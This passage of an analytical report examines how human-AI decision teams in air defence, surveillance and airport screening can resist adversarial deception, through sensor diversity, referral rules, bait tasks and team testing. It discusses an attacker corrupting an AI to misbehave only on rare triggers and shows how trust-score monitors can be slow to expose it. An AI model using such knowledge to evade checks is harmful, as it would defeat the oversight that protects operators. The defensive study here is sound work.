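Showing where each claim comes from would help an operator notice when several reports repeat one original. A display might say "five reports, one source", which takes a second to read. Somebody has to trace the reports as they enter the system, because an operator with a minute to decide can't do it. There is little direct evidence for this defence, and the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues gives reason for doubt, because people who could see that the system's two sources conflicted did not rely on it less. An opponent can also plant the same story under several names. The display would then show several sources, and somebody would have to check each one separately.

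A sensor that works on a different principle gives better protection. Suppose a decoy drone fools a radar classifier 90% of the time and a thermal camera 20% of the time, while each sensor recognises 95% of armed drones. If their errors are independent and the crew fires only when both agree, the results are:

| Rule | Decoys the crew fires at | Armed drones the crew fires at |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 90% | 95% |
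| Radar and camera must agree | 18% | 90% |

The crew saves a lot of ammunition but lets through twice as many armed drones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those drones would hit. An opponent who learns about the camera can put a heater in each decoy. If the decoys then fool the camera 80% of the time, the crew fires at 72% of them. The camera has lost most of its value, but the opponent now has to pay for the heaters, and the decoys have to carry the extra weight.

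People and machines can also complement each other in this way. The same dissertation reports 50 exercises in which one side attacked and the other defended. Analysts alone detected 46% of the attacks, the AI alone 39%, and the two together 71%. If their misses had been independent and an alarm from either had counted as a detection, they would have detected 67% together. The observed 71% suggests that they tended to catch different attacks, or that they helped each other. But detection rates leave out false alarms, which usually increase when either party can raise an alarm.

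Adding a colleague who judges the same evidence helps less. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that second opinions from other people made decision-makers rely less on an AI, whether it was right or wrong. The drop was larger when the colleagues disagreed with the AI. The second opinions therefore lowered a but raised b.

### Rules for handing cases to people

Machines can decide the easy cases and pass the hard ones to an operator. Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, use one such rule in a simulated surveillance team of ground robots with cameras, an AI that labels their images, and a human analyst, all under a command centre. The AI divides a total of 1 between its belief in each label and its uncertainty, u. It consults the analyst only if u is above 0.25, because a human judgment costs ten times as much as an automatic one. It then combines their views:

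P(label i) = Bᵢ + u·Hᵢ

Here Bᵢ is the AI's belief in the label and Hᵢ is the probability the analyst gives it. Suppose the AI's belief is 0.60 for "car" and 0.10 for "truck", which leaves u at 0.30. If the analyst is certain that it is a truck, "truck" gets 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, while "car" stays at 0.60. If the team chooses the label with the higher figure, it chooses "car", so a team can ask for the analyst's opinion without giving them the decision.

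A more serious weakness is that the analyst never sees a decoy that keeps u below 0.25, unless the team also checks a random sample of the easy cases.

People make more mistakes when they are busy. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes an algorithm that accounts for this when choosing which cases to refer. In a first experiment, 28 people classified objects as hostile or non-hostile under four levels of task load. The researchers measured the rates of correctly identified hostile objects and false alarms at each level, which the algorithm uses to choose referrals. A second experiment compared two policies based on these measurements.

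An invented example shows why this can work better than a fixed threshold. A machine has 20 ambiguous tracks and gets 25% of such tracks wrong. An operator gets 10% wrong when handling six of them, but 30% when handling 15.

| Tracks handed to the operator | Expected mistakes, all 20 tracks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4.1 |
| 15 | 5.75 |

Handing the operator most of the hard cases is worse than handing over none. An opponent who knows that the machine passes on ambiguous tracks can send many of them, so the rule for handing cases over needs to limit how many the operator receives. The rule should also be based on error rates measured under deception, since those measured under ordinary conditions may be far too low.

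### Bait tasks

The team that Wan and colleagues describe also looks for members that an attacker has taken over. The command centre sets bait tasks, which look like normal work but have answers that only the centre knows. It might send a robot to photograph an object it has planted, give the AI a simulated detection, or show the analyst an image it has already verified. A member that fails is reinstalled, retrained or, in the analyst's case, replaced.

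Each member has a trust score:

trust = (C + 10) / (N + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

N is the number of tasks completed, C is the number that matched the team's consensus, and t is time. A score below 0.3 triggers a bait task. This rule can be slow to expose a member with a good record. Suppose an AI matches the consensus in its first 100 tasks, and an attacker then makes it disagree every time. Without the time factor, its score would take 257 disagreements to fall below 0.3. With the time factor, and at one task per unit of time, it would take 170. The formula has the same weakness as an operator who trusts a machine because of its long record. Giving every member regular bait tasks would be safer.

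In the simulation, the full system succeeded in far more missions than a baseline without these defences. Wan and colleagues give its success rate under heavy attack as about 60%, 70% and 80% in different parts of the paper, while the baseline's rate fell below 10%. They put the extra operating cost at 20–30%.

Reported mission success was also 25% higher with a shared mental model than without one. The shared model is a common record of the members' tasks, positions and reliability, so the 25% difference does not measure the effect of bait tasks. It doesn't isolate the effect of the shared record either, because the systems without one also had an AI that didn't ask the analyst about uncertain images.

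The analyst was simulated and no people took part. The researchers also chose the chance that an attack would succeed, from 30% against a robot to 5% against the analyst. The AI learned from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs that has no categories for people or trees, two of the five kinds of object the team was looking for. The results therefore show that bait tasks can work under the simulation's assumptions, but not how well they would work in the field.

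An informed attacker would make the corrupted AI behave normally on almost everything. If only one kind of image in 100 triggers the fault, the command centre would need 69 randomly chosen baits for an even chance of exposing it. Baits aimed at the cases the attacker would most want to corrupt should do better.

### Training and practice with faulty systems

Training takes no time during the decision, but its effects vary. The medical review of AI-assisted decisions cites studies in which knowledge of AI had no effect on people's performance or made it worse. The West Point and Israeli studies don't establish what training or explanations achieve, because their results have other plausible causes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a fictional diagnosis task.

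Teaching people about their own errors has also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes in written cases designed to provoke such errors. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

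Practice with a system that fails is more promising, because operators can learn what the failure looks like and what to do next. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's volunteers noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied, which suggests that seeing failures keeps people checking. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes training officers in a fictional scenario, Operation Broken Signal, in which an adversary disrupts and distorts their information, but it gives no evidence that the training works.

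A good exercise includes working systems as well as broken ones. Officers who meet a deception in every session could learn to reject whatever the machine recommends. They would then accept fewer wrong recommendations in the exercise but reject more correct ones on duty. Instructors also have to keep changing the tricks, since an opponent can avoid the ones that officers have practised.

### Testing the team instead of the model

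Testing a classifier alone can measure its accuracy, but not whether it improves people's decisions or whether they override it in the right cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared a judge's decisions about cash bail with and without recommendations from a risk-assessment tool. The recommendations did not significantly improve the decisions, and the judge did not reliably override the tool in the right cases.

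For a team that may face deception, testers can insert known errors into the machine's advice and compare four conditions:

| Condition | Machine's errors | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | The operators' own error rate |
| Ordinary errors | 20%, placed at random | a and b without deception |
| Deception | 20%, placed at weak points | a and b with deception |
| After repair | 5%, placed at random | Whether operators still reject right advice |

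Keeping the error rate at 20% in both middle conditions separates the effect of deception from the effect of a less accurate machine, which the Santa Barbara experiment could not do. People who know the team should choose the weak points, such as night-time tracks or cases the operators usually find easy. Some tests should mislead only the machine, and others should also give the operators false evidence.

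Recording people's answers before they see the advice helps testers tell whether they rely too much on the advice or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it as over-reliance when a person switches from a right answer to wrong advice. A person who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice has relied too much on themselves. Cases where the first answer matches the advice give no information about reliance, but they still count towards a and b. Because answering first may itself protect people from being misled, testers should also measure some operators who see the advice immediately.

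Overall agreement with the machine is a poor measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can do well with an accurate system merely by complying with it. Testers need plenty of wrong recommendations to find out whether operators can tell the difference. The approximate margin of error for a, at 95% confidence, is:

± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

If operators accept 30% of wrong recommendations, the margin of error is 20 percentage points with 20 wrong recommendations and 9 points with 100. A one-day exercise with a few inserted errors can reveal a serious weakness, but it can't show that a small change to the display has fixed it.

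### How airports test screeners

Airports have inserted false threats into real baggage screening for many years. The method, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. If it had, they examine the bag again without the false item; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

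Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners at a European airport examined over four years. The system aimed to add a false threat to 2.9% of bags, and a screener's score was the share of these threats they found.

Chance affects a score based on only a few images, because some threats are much harder to see than others. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the differences in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. If a test has reliability r, making it k times as long should raise reliability to:

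k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fit their data well. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required 125 images per screener on average, or about 4,300 bags. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score can send someone back for training, required 214 images. The number of images needed rose over the years as more screeners scored near the maximum, which made them harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have got used to the stored images.

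The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who scored higher on the inserted images were more likely to find the real items. But scores were higher on the inserted images than in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of the false threats will probably find a smaller share of the real ones.

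The odds of detection in the hardest covert tests were about 12% of those in the easiest. A screener who finds 90% of the easiest items would therefore find about half of the hardest. A smuggler would choose an item that is hard to detect, so a test of deception needs to include errors aimed at weak points.

False items inserted into X-ray images to test screeners sometimes look artificial. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 screeners examine images from an airport. In about one in six, the false item lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the miss rate at that airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%, so the flaw makes screeners look slightly better than they are. Inserted errors in other fields could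 have similar flaws, such as a false intelligence report in a slightly wrong format.

Inserting false threats also keeps screeners used to finding something, which helps because people often miss things they rarely see. But screeners who only ever see false threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it did not insert one. Covert tests with real items help prevent this.

The airport's scores don't quite measure *a*, because the scanners in Buser and colleagues' study had no automatic explosive detection. The scores show what screeners miss on their own. Maguire and Dunn evaluated inserted threats for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a scanner that did detect explosives automatically. Testers could measure *a* with such a scanner by inserting threats that it fails to flag and counting how often screeners clear the bags.

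The scores also leave out b. The airport's system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those had broken a rule, for example on liquids. A screener who rejected every bag would get a perfect score, even though the airport could not operate that way. Testers could measure false alarms by inserting complete images of harmless bags. If the machine gives advice, they would pair each image with a correct "clear" from the machine.

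An air-defence unit can copy most of this airport practice, but it should not add false missiles to a live weapon's display. Airport staff can remove the false item and look again, whereas a crew might fire. The unit would need a simulator or a system that can't launch, and crews may behave differently when they know they can't fire.

### The cost in speed

Organisations automated many of these loops because people were too slow, so an extra check can undo part of the benefit. Figures implied by Buçinca and colleagues' experiment suggest that cognitive forcing would lower accuracy by about four points when the adviser is wrong 5% of the time and raise it by about five when the adviser is wrong 40% of the time. If the pause also made 2% of decisions come too late, the loss would grow to about six points and the gain would shrink to three. In air defence, where any late decision could let a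 missile through, even a three-point gain might not justify the delay.

But many protections take no time during the decision. The Patriot crew, for example, lacked communications equipment and IFF codes that would have given them more evidence in the same minute. Units can also practise with faulty displays and run bait tasks during quiet periods.

Summers argues that the technology that speeds up targeting should also improve the quality of oversight. Software would do this if it showed the operator a newer photograph while they were reading a recommendation, but not if it only added another target to the list.

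A team can also reserve its slower checks for times when deception seems likely, for example when two sensors start to disagree more than usual. An opponent who learns what triggers these checks can set them off just before a real attack. The team therefore needs to know how many real threats it would miss while working slowly, which it can measure in an exercise, and to have a rule for returning to normal speed.
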